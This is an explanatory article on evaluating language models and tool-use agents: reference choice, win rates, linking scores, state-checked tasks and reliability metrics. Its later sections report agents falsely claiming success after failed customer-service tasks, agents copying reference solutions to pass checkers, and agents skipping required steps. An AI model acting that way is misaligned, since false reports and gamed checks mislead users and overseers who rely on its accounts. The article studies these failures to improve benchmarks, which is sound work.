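AlpacaEval's developers replaced its reference model, text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 Turbo on 3 January 2024, less than a year after the benchmark's launch. They did this to make the test harder and to reflect the state of the art. GPT-4 already had a 95.3% win rate against the old reference.

If GPT-4 Turbo became the reference, the old reference's score would presumably drop from 50% to less than 5%, even though the old model had not changed.

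The developers also replaced the judge, GPT-4, with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave a probability that one answer was better instead of picking a winner. A model's old and new scores therefore differ because of the opponent, the judge and the scoring, and separating the three effects requires further runs. The developers kept the old configuration as a setting, so anyone with access to both judges could score a model both ways. As a shortcut, the regression behind the length-controlled scores can also predict a model's win rate against a different reference. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it assumes that a model's strength carries over from one opponent to another.

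Updating AlpacaEval once did not keep it current for long. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024 and includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. In August 2025 the toolkit added an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge, but its scores aren't comparable with the published ones.

Arena-Hard also changed its reference system. In version 0.1, LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* compared models' answers to 500 prompts with those of GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4 snapshot, and GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. Version 2.0 also has 250 creative writing prompts, and its reference appears to be o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a collection of published results, lists o3-mini at exactly 50 in September 2025, with DeepSeek R1 at 57.4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 54.2 and Qwen3-32B at 44. So the new reference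 was close in strength to these models. Scores from the two versions can't form one series, because both the prompts and the reference changed.

On these prompts, o3-mini was the most informative of the 22 references that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. But with GPT-OSS 20B as the judge, o3-mini reproduced the all-pairs ranking slightly worse than the average reference (a Kendall correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.873). A benchmark that changes its judge should therefore recheck its reference.

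### Professionals as the reference

OpenAI's GDPval uses human work, rather than a model's, as the reference. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, and graders compare a model's finished work on each task with a professional's. The professional's work remains available after a company shuts down a model, and readers can understand a score against it without knowing how good GPT-3.5 was.

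The published score counts both wins and ties as full successes. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports a score of 13.7% for GPT-4o, from 2024, and *LLM Benchmark Watch* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Graders therefore preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's on 15.1% of tasks, but the remaining 84.9% includes any ties as well as the tasks on which they preferred the model's work. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, for example, counting each tie as half a win would lower the score to 74.9%.

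GDPval is starting to saturate, but it still has some room for higher scores. If we ignore ties, a small gain in strength adds about half as many points at 84.9% as it would at 50%. A model that beat GPT-5.5 in two of every three comparisons would score about 92%.

There is less evidence for the models that followed. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September. On GDPval-AA v2, a separate version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored about the same. That could mean the two models are equally good or that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

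OpenAI still uses GDPval. Its December report on business customers, *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), relates gains on the test to growth in the use of frontier models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation between GPT-5.6's gains and usage growth as 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, a correlation of that size could well be due to chance. But GPT-5.6 improved more in some departments than in others, which suggests that at least some of the tasks still leave room for improvement.

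ToolBench could use people in the same way. They would have to solve each task, such as finding the birthday surprise for the Hailee Steinfeld fan, with the same APIs that the agents get. At 20 minutes a task, the 765 tasks would take 255 hours, and the solutions would become outdated as the APIs change, as any reference solutions would. A human reference is also fixed, so once agents nearly always beat it, the maintainers would need harder tasks or better human solutions, such as the best of several attempts.

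### Checking a reference on ten tasks

The chat-model studies favored references of middling strength, but researchers often don't know in advance which agents will be middling. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a small pilot could identify them. They randomly drew ten prompts and a few models, calculated how informative each of the 22 references was on that sample, and repeated this 30 times. The correlation between these estimates and the values from all 750 prompts was above 0.86 with at least three models in the sample, and above 0.91 with at least eight. The strongest and weakest models were always among the three least informative references.

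For eight tool-use agents, the procedure might look like this:

1. Run all eight agents on ten tasks, which takes 80 runs. The full test can reuse these solutions.
2. Have the judge compare every pair of agents on every task. This takes 28 × 10 = 280 comparisons.
3. Treat each agent as the reference in turn. For the 21 pairs among the other seven agents, count how often the two members get different verdicts.
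4. Use the agent with the highest count as the reference in the full test, and report how informative it turned out to be there.

The full test would take 7 × 765 = 5,355 comparisons, so the pilot adds about 5% to the judging. The pilot is better at ruling out bad references than at finding the best one. In the chat data, 12 of the 22 models were between 58% and 61.1% informative, and ten prompts are too few to reliably rank models that close together. Choosing the wrong one of the 12 would make little difference. On ToolBench, a pilot should probably include a few tasks of each type, since an agent that is mid-strength on single-tool tasks may not be mid-strength on I3.

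Running more tasks does not make up for a poorly chosen reference. In the same study, the ranking based on the average reference agreed better with human rankings as the number of prompts grew, and at around 600 prompts it did almost as well as the ranking from comparing all pairs. The ranking based on o3, the strongest model, stayed far behind regardless of the number of prompts.

### Using several references

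A benchmark can also depend less on any single reference by using several and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with one random reference and added others one by one. The average Kendall correlation with the all-pairs ranking rose from 0.92 with one reference to 1 with all 22 models as references, which is equivalent to comparing all pairs. The correlation also varied less as they added references.

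Adding 21 references to a random one raised the correlation from 0.92 to 1. Choosing a random reference instead of the strongest model improved the correlation more, because the strongest model's was only 0.82. Extra references are mainly a safeguard for benchmarks whose candidates differ a lot in strength, where an opponent that suits the small models is too weak for the large ones.

The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of references. With three references, each new agent needs 2,295 comparisons on StableToolBench instead of 765. The maintainers also have to store three sets of solutions and replace any reference that falls too far behind, so using several references only postpones the need to update.

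### Linking the old reference to the new one

When a benchmark does change its reference, an overlap period can connect the two series:

1. Run the new reference on all the tasks, with the same API responses that the old one received.
2. Compare the two references directly.
3. Compare several agents, from weak to strong, with both references.
4. Check whether the results against the new reference predict those against the old one.
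5. Publish both scores for a while, and drop the old one if the predictions hold.

Suppose an agent beats the new reference 60% of the time, and the new reference beats the old one 90% of the time. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.9/0.1 = 9. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so the agent's odds against the old reference are 13.5, a win rate of 13.5/14.5 = 93.1%. Running the agent directly against the old reference tests this prediction. If each of the three comparisons uses 765 tasks, sampling error alone could produce a direct result between roughly 90% and 95%. A result of 85% would mean that multiplying the odds doesn't work for this agent.

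The prediction could fail if the two references are closely related. If both are OpenAI models, the new one's 90% win rate may overstate its strength against other opponents. Applying the factor of 1.37 that Bakshi and colleagues found for versions of the same chat model would lower the prediction from 93% to 88%. The overlap should therefore include several agents from different developers. If the predictions are wrong for many of them, the two series have no common scale and the maintainers should publish them separately.

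With five linking agents whose solutions are already stored, StableToolBench would need 765 new runs and 4,590 comparisons. If the judge has also changed, comparing the five agents with the old reference again adds 3,825 comparisons. The overlap also has to start while the old reference can still be run. It is too late for the original GPT-3.5 snapshot, so any link to it now depends on stored solutions. An open-weight model such as Qwen3-235B, the reference in *ToolGate*, would be safer because anyone can keep a copy.

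Linking scores across references also becomes less reliable with each change of reference. After three changes, each to a system that beats the previous one 90% of the time, the agent in the example would have a predicted score of 99.9% against the first reference. No direct test of ordinary size could check that figure. Reports covering a long series of references should therefore give estimated strengths, which aren't compressed near 100% as win rates are, along with their margins of error.

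### Pools without a permanent opponent

A pool of agents needs no permanent reference. The agents are compared with each other, the Bradley-Terry model estimates their strengths from the results, and old agents drop out as new ones join. Comparing all pairs of eight agents on StableToolBench takes 21,420 comparisons, and adding a ninth agent takes 6,120 more if it is compared with all the others. In the Swim tournament, the ninth agent would face only three opponents, which would take 2,295 comparisons.

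*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of human judgments further by choosing both the pairs and the prompts during the test. A sorting algorithm picks one pair of models at a time. The program gives each model in the pair an evidence score that starts at 1. After each human judgment, it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. If it estimates that the better model wins 60% of the time, for example, it multiplies them by 1.2 and 0.8. It names a winner when one score reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of naming the worse model, so the threshold for a 5% risk is 20. Checking the scores after every judgment doesn't raise this risk.

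With randomly chosen prompts, the expected number of judgments for a pair is roughly

ln(1/α) / (W ln 2W + (1 − W) ln 2(1 − W)),

where W is the better model's true win rate. For a 5% risk, this gives:

| Better model's win rate (%) | Approximate number of judgments |
|---|---|
| 90 | 8 |
| 75 | 23 |
| 60 | 149 |
| 55 | 598 |

A fixed test on StableToolBench would use 765 comparisons for each of these pairs. To reduce the number further, the program uses a language model to predict which prompts will produce a clear preference. It picks those prompts more often and weights the results to correct for this. In experiments, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues could rank models with about 7% to 22% of the full budget.

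The savings could matter even more for tool-use agents, which would have to attempt only the tasks the program picked. But the method leaves out ties, which are common in some ToolBench results. It also controls only errors from chance, not a judge's consistent preferences.

Another weakness of pool scores is that they can shift when the pool's members change. Suppose A and B each win half of their direct comparisons. Then C joins, and A beats C 80% of the time while B beats C only 60% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, the Bradley-Terry model now predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, although their direct results haven't changed. If C had instead lost more often to B than to A, the model would have put B ahead.

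Fixing one member's score doesn't prevent this. Only the differences between Chatbot Arena scores are meaningful, so LMArena needs a fixed point to compare periods. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes the score of an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. Other models' scores still changed over time as users sent more coding questions and other hard prompts. In 2025 the site also began letting users continue a conversation with a new pair of models, which both see the previous winner's answer. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds, and including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Mixtral is worse at coding than at other tasks, an increase in coding questions would raise every other model's score even if none of them had improved.

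Randomness in the models' answers can also affect their ranking. Language models choose their words partly at random, and researchers can give several models the same random numbers or generate separate ones for each. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that this choice can change a ranking of three or more models based on pairwise comparisons, even with unlimited data. The size of this effect for tool-use agents is unknown.

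### When a paper doesn't need an outside reference

Much of this effort is only necessary for a leaderboard. Don-Yehiya and colleagues noticed several papers that used a fixed reference without needing one, and they propose a decision tree:

1. If there is a natural control, such as a similar existing method, compare the new system with it and draw no conclusions about other pairs.
2. If there is no natural control and there are at most three systems, compare all pairs.
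3. If there are four or more systems but the paper doesn't need a full ranking, compare only the pairs that matter for its claims.
4. If it does need a full ranking, choose a reference of middling strength with the help of similar leaderboards, check it on a small sample, and report how informative it was.

With three systems, comparing all pairs takes three comparisons per task, as many as comparing each system with an outside reference. With four systems, it takes six instead of four, and the difference grows as more systems are added.

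For the first case, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend making the new system itself the reference. This would suit most papers on tool-use agents. Suppose a paper compares a new agent with five rivals, one of which is GPT-3.5 with ReAct. Comparing the new agent with each rival takes 3,825 comparisons on StableToolBench. Papers usually compare the new agent and the other four rivals with GPT-3.5 ReAct, which takes the same number. But only the first design tests the new agent directly against every rival, including ReAct with the new agent's own model, if that is among them.

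However, other papers can't easily reuse results measured against the new agent. If that agent is much stronger than its rivals, their scores against it will also be a poor guide to how they compare with one another, but a paper doesn't need that ranking if it only claims that the new agent beats them. Authors who want to contribute to a shared series can also report scores against the standard reference in another column.

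### What to report

Whichever reference researchers choose, a reader needs the following to interpret the score:

- The reference's model snapshot, scaffold and instructions, and whether its solutions are old or new. On AlpacaEval 2.0, asking the reference model for as much detail as possible raised its score from 50% to 64%, and asking it to be concise lowered the score to 23%.
- The reference's pass rate on the same tasks and with the same judge as the candidates'.
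- The judge's snapshot and prompt, the number of verdicts per comparison, and how often the judge agrees with people on comparisons of this kind.
- The credit for a tie, and whether the average gives equal weight to every task or to every task group.
- The number of wins, losses and ties in each group, preferably with a file of the verdicts on individual tasks so that others can run paired tests.
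- A 95% interval for each win rate and for the difference between the leading agents, with a note on whether it includes variation between runs.
- The limit on steps or calls for every system, including the reference, and the tokens or money that each one actually used.
- The share of informative comparisons, if the paper ranks several candidates against one reference.
- A head-to-head comparison with the strongest rival on the same tasks. On StableToolBench this takes 765 comparisons and no new runs if the rival's solutions are available.

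## When is it better to score the agent on the task itself?

If a program can check the result of a task, researchers can score an agent on whether it achieved that result, without comparing it to a baseline. This suits tasks that change stored data, such as rebooking a flight or refunding an order. The researchers put a database into a known state, let the agent act on it through its tools, and compare the final state with the required one. ToolEval's pass rate doesn't use a baseline either, but it relies on a judge to assess the solution.

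### A stray star

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has 323 tasks of this kind, built around simulated versions of three Tencent products. In one task, a user of the mobile game Honor of Kings wants to tidy up their friend list. The agent has to find the closest friend who meets several conditions, give that friend a star and set the relationship to "best buddy". It also has to delete every friend who hasn't played with the user in the last 30 days, has an intimacy score below 200 and has no special relationship with them.

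To produce the answer key, a model with direct access to the database carried out the task on a temporary copy, and a program recorded every change. Three models with the same access then tried to reproduce the changes, and Zheng and colleagues kept the task only if at least two succeeded. The agent under test starts from a fresh copy of the database and can use only the game's own tools.

Tencent's model Hy3 made 46 calls on this task and passed seven of the eight checks. Each friendship record has two star fields, one for each player, and Hy3 first set the wrong one. It later set the right one but never cleared the wrong one. The run failed because the final state has to match the answer key exactly.

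A judge would probably not notice the stray star in a written summary, and the player might not care either. The rule seems harsh for a friend list but makes more sense for refunds, where one extra change could mean paying the wrong customer.

### Fluent accounts of failure

Suppose the birthday request had included ordering the gift, and two agents get a server error from the shop. One admits that it could not place the order, and the other writes that the Spider-Woman mask is on its way. A state check would find no order and fail both. Under ToolEval's rules, the judge would compare the two failures. The judge is told to look for factual accuracy, which should favor the honest agent, but judges may not follow that instruction closely enough to prefer it.

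Advani (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the database after each conversation. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done what the customer wanted. Advani gave a sample of the conversations to five judge models, with five different prompts. Given one false claim of success and one real success, the best combination of model and prompt rated the false claim as more likely to be a failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

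The judges did worse when both agents had failed. If one agent falsely claimed success and the other admitted failure, the judges usually rated the honest agent as more likely to have failed. This happened in 70% to 82% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. The judges scored each conversation separately, and stronger judges now exist, so a current model comparing two solutions side by side may do better. But much of a weak agent's win rate comes from tasks that both agents failed, and an agent could gain the most credit from a confident false report on those tasks.

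### At least once, on average and every time

An agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent run, its chance of succeeding at least once in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. Papers call these pass@k and pass^k and average them over all tasks. Zheng and colleagues ran each model three times on every task. These are some of their results:

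| Model | At least one run (%) | Average (%) | All three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 87.6 | 73.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0 | 72.0 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 68.8 | 50.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.5 | 66.1 | 52.3 |
| Hy3 | 74.3 | 50.2 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 34.5 | 17.3 |

The three scores for Kimi-K3 imply that it completed 190 tasks in all three runs, 52 in two, 41 in one and 40 in none. If every task had been equally hard for it, with the same average it would have completed about 40% of the tasks in all three runs and 98% in at least one. Opus 4.8 has a higher average than Grok 4.5, but there were fewer tasks that it completed in all three runs, so a customer who needs consistency might prefer Grok 4.5.

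With more runs, the gap widens between the share of tasks an agent completes on average and the share it completes every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of the tasks on average and 47.5% in all 20 runs. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

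The at-least-once score is useful when someone can recognize the successful attempt, as with code that has good tests. It is of little use for refunds, because each failed attempt may already have changed a customer's account.

Like win rates, task scores depend on the agent's tools as well as its model. When Zheng and colleagues also let the agents run code, Opus 4.8 rose from third place to first, with an average of 81.1%.

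### Right result, wrong procedure

A correct final state may not be enough. An agent that orders the mask twice and cancels one order leaves the right state, but it has charged the user twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) makes this point about agents that retry after an unclear error, when the first attempt may have worked.

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) scores the result and the procedure separately. The agents work in an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform for software projects. They have to read several files, create one issue, write a report and verify the result, while the test program injects faults such as a temporary limit on requests. Of the 1,879 runs with known outcomes, 318 reached the correct state but did not meet every requirement, and in 311 of these the agent had skipped required reading. With no faults and a neutral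 reminder, GPT-4.1 reached the correct state in all 32 observed runs but met every requirement in only 17.

The prompt contained the exact text of the issue and the report, so the agents could produce the right files without reading anything. Skipping the reading shows that they did not follow instructions, not that they could not do the work. Publishing both scores lets readers decide which matters.

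Tasks that only look something up leave the database unchanged, so a checker has to compare answers instead. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) turns database questions with known answers into tasks for more than 2,500 tools. Its completion rate is the share of tasks on which the agent returns the correct answer. When calling the tools directly, the best model completed 7%, 16% or 47% of tasks, depending on which of three sets of APIs it had. With ReAct, the best results were 15%, 17% and 50%.

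Elder and colleagues compare their completion rates with 70.4% for GPT-4 with DFSDT on ToolBench, but that figure is its win rate against GPT-3.5 with ReAct. The mistake hardly matters here because the pass rate was 71.1%. For Claude-2 with ReAct, the same mistake would have replaced a pass rate of 6.8% with a win rate of 34.4%.

### When the checker is wrong

A scoring program applies its rules consistently, even when the rules are wrong. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako et al., 2026) reports a serious scoring error, found while translating tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark behind tau2-bench, into Japanese. If an agent repeatedly gave an empty response, the program treated this as a technical fault and left the run out of the average. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave empty responses in half of its airline runs and scored 93.3%, the highest of the eleven models compared and 8 points above GPT-5.6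 Sol. When the researchers reran the test and counted empty responses as failures, it scored 28.7%.

They also found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and the instructions didn't specify which to use, so the agent could fail by guessing wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks in an older version.

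Sometimes the simulated tools are at fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a clinical benchmark, MedAgentBench, whose tool reports that it has updated a patient's record when it has changed nothing. The grader accepts that report as evidence. The benchmark's developers documented that it does not write to the records, but the agent never sees this. The score therefore measures whether the agent sent the right request, which may still be worth knowing, but it does not check the final state of the records.

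Agents can also exploit a checker. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined passing runs and found agents copying reference solutions from a code project's history. Blocking the route an agent had used did not always help, because the same information could remain available elsewhere. The paper recommends testing each repair with new runs and checking how the agents passed.

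These problems are a reason to maintain checkers, but they don't make a judge's preference safer by default. A broken tool or an ambiguous request affects both kinds of score. With an explicit rule, other researchers can at least find the error and recalculate the results, as Yano and colleagues did.

### Absolute scores reach a ceiling too

Claude Fable 5 completed 99.4% of the telecom tasks in J-tau, which leaves almost no room to measure a better agent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the strongest coding systems fail fewer than 1% of its correctly graded tasks, and concludes that small differences in their scores don't reflect capability. Tests like these can still compare cheaper systems, or show that an update has broken something that used to work.

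Harder tasks give scores some room to rise again. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generated new tasks for tau2-bench, and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 28% and 61% on them, compared with between 82% and 94% in most of the original tests. Sierra, the company behind tau-bench, added a banking test in March 2026 in which agents have to search a large collection of documents. The best model completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first try. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, with two other models less than a point behind.

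New tasks start a new series of scores, just as a new reference system does, and a change in the test conditions can too. When Scale AI changed the judge and the limit on tool calls in its MCP-Atlas benchmark in April 2026, it had to rescore every model on the leaderboard.

### Work with no single right result

Requests for research reports and travel plans, like the original birthday request, have many good answers. A checker can confirm that a trip stays within budget and that the hotel has a free room, but not that the traveler would enjoy the trip. A direct comparison can show which of two valid plans is better.

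A judge with a reference answer is a compromise. In *MCP-AgentBench*, Guo, Xu and colleagues use one to mark each of 600 tasks as a pass or a fail, and instruct it to accept any answer that meets the user's main need. They avoid a finer scale because they consider graded scores of open-ended work unreliable and easier to manipulate. They also leave out tools that keep information from one task to the next, because resetting them is difficult. Bookings and orders often need such tools, so the most consequential tasks can be the hardest to include.

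Li and colleagues combine the two approaches. Every task has checks on the database, and 30 tasks also have yes-or-no requirements for the final message, such as whether it contains a required disclosure. This catches an agent that makes the right change but tells the customer something false. It still doesn't measure how much better one acceptable message is than another.

### Choosing between the scores

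The most useful number for a company that wants an agent to process refunds is the share of tasks the agent completes every time. The company can't infer from a 64% win rate over GPT-3.5 with ReAct how many customers will get their money. A head-to-head comparison is more useful to a reader choosing between two research assistants that both produce accurate reports, since both pass rates would be near 100%.

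A checker takes more work to build than a judge's prompt, because someone has to create the database and the answer key. After that, each verdict costs almost nothing, and most of the expense is running the agent. According to Zheng and colleagues, one pass through the 323 tasks costs about $1,100 with Opus 4.8 and $17 with Hy3. Running 507 tasks 20 times, as Li and colleagues did, takes 10,140 runs per agent. A win rate usually needs only one run per task, but this saves runs by leaving reliability unmeasured, since win rates also vary between runs.

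Absolute scores should also be more stable over time. A simulated database doesn't change when a real service shuts down, and no company can retire the checker. But many benchmarks use a language model to simulate the customer, and replacing that model can shift the scores. Yano and colleagues compared several models for this role before choosing the one that distorted the results least.

When agents succeed on almost every task, repeated runs can reveal differences that an average hides. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task would complete 82% of the tasks in all of 20 runs, and one that succeeds 99.5% of the time would complete 90%. This only works if the failures are spread over many tasks. If each agent always fails the same few tasks, the share of tasks it completes in every run is no lower than its average success rate.

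### Reporting both

Researchers can count wins and losses without a judge if the tasks have checkable results. Gupta did this to test whether advice after a tool failure helps more than a neutral reminder. With GPT-4o mini, only the agent with advice succeeded in 2 of 216 pairs, only the agent with the reminder succeeded in 20, and both had the same outcome in the other 194. Counting each tie as half a win gives the advice a win rate of 45.8%. The earlier formula, W = 1/2 + (p − q)/2, is exact for win rates computed this way, so they cannot produce cycles, but they contain no information about quality beyond the two pass rates.

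To measure quality as well, researchers can have a judge compare only the tasks that both agents completed, and report that result separately. Suppose agents A and B attempt 100 tasks:

| Verified outcome | Tasks | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 50 | A on 15, B on 35 |
| Only A succeeds | 20 | Not needed |
| Only B succeeds | 10 | Not needed |
| Both fail | 20 | Not used |

Agent A completes 70 tasks and agent B completes 60, but B does better work on 70% of the tasks both complete. Under ToolBench's scoring, A would have a win rate of 45% if the tasks both fail were split evenly. A reader who saw only that number would conclude that B was the better agent, and would not learn that B leaves ten more tasks unfinished.

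Task scores should be reported with the number of tokens each agent used. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports both for APEX-Agents, a test of professional work that uses ReAct as the scaffold for every model rather than as a baseline for comparison. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 49.6% of the tasks (±3.9 points), and Claude Fable 5 completed 45.0% (±4.1) with 70% fewer tokens.
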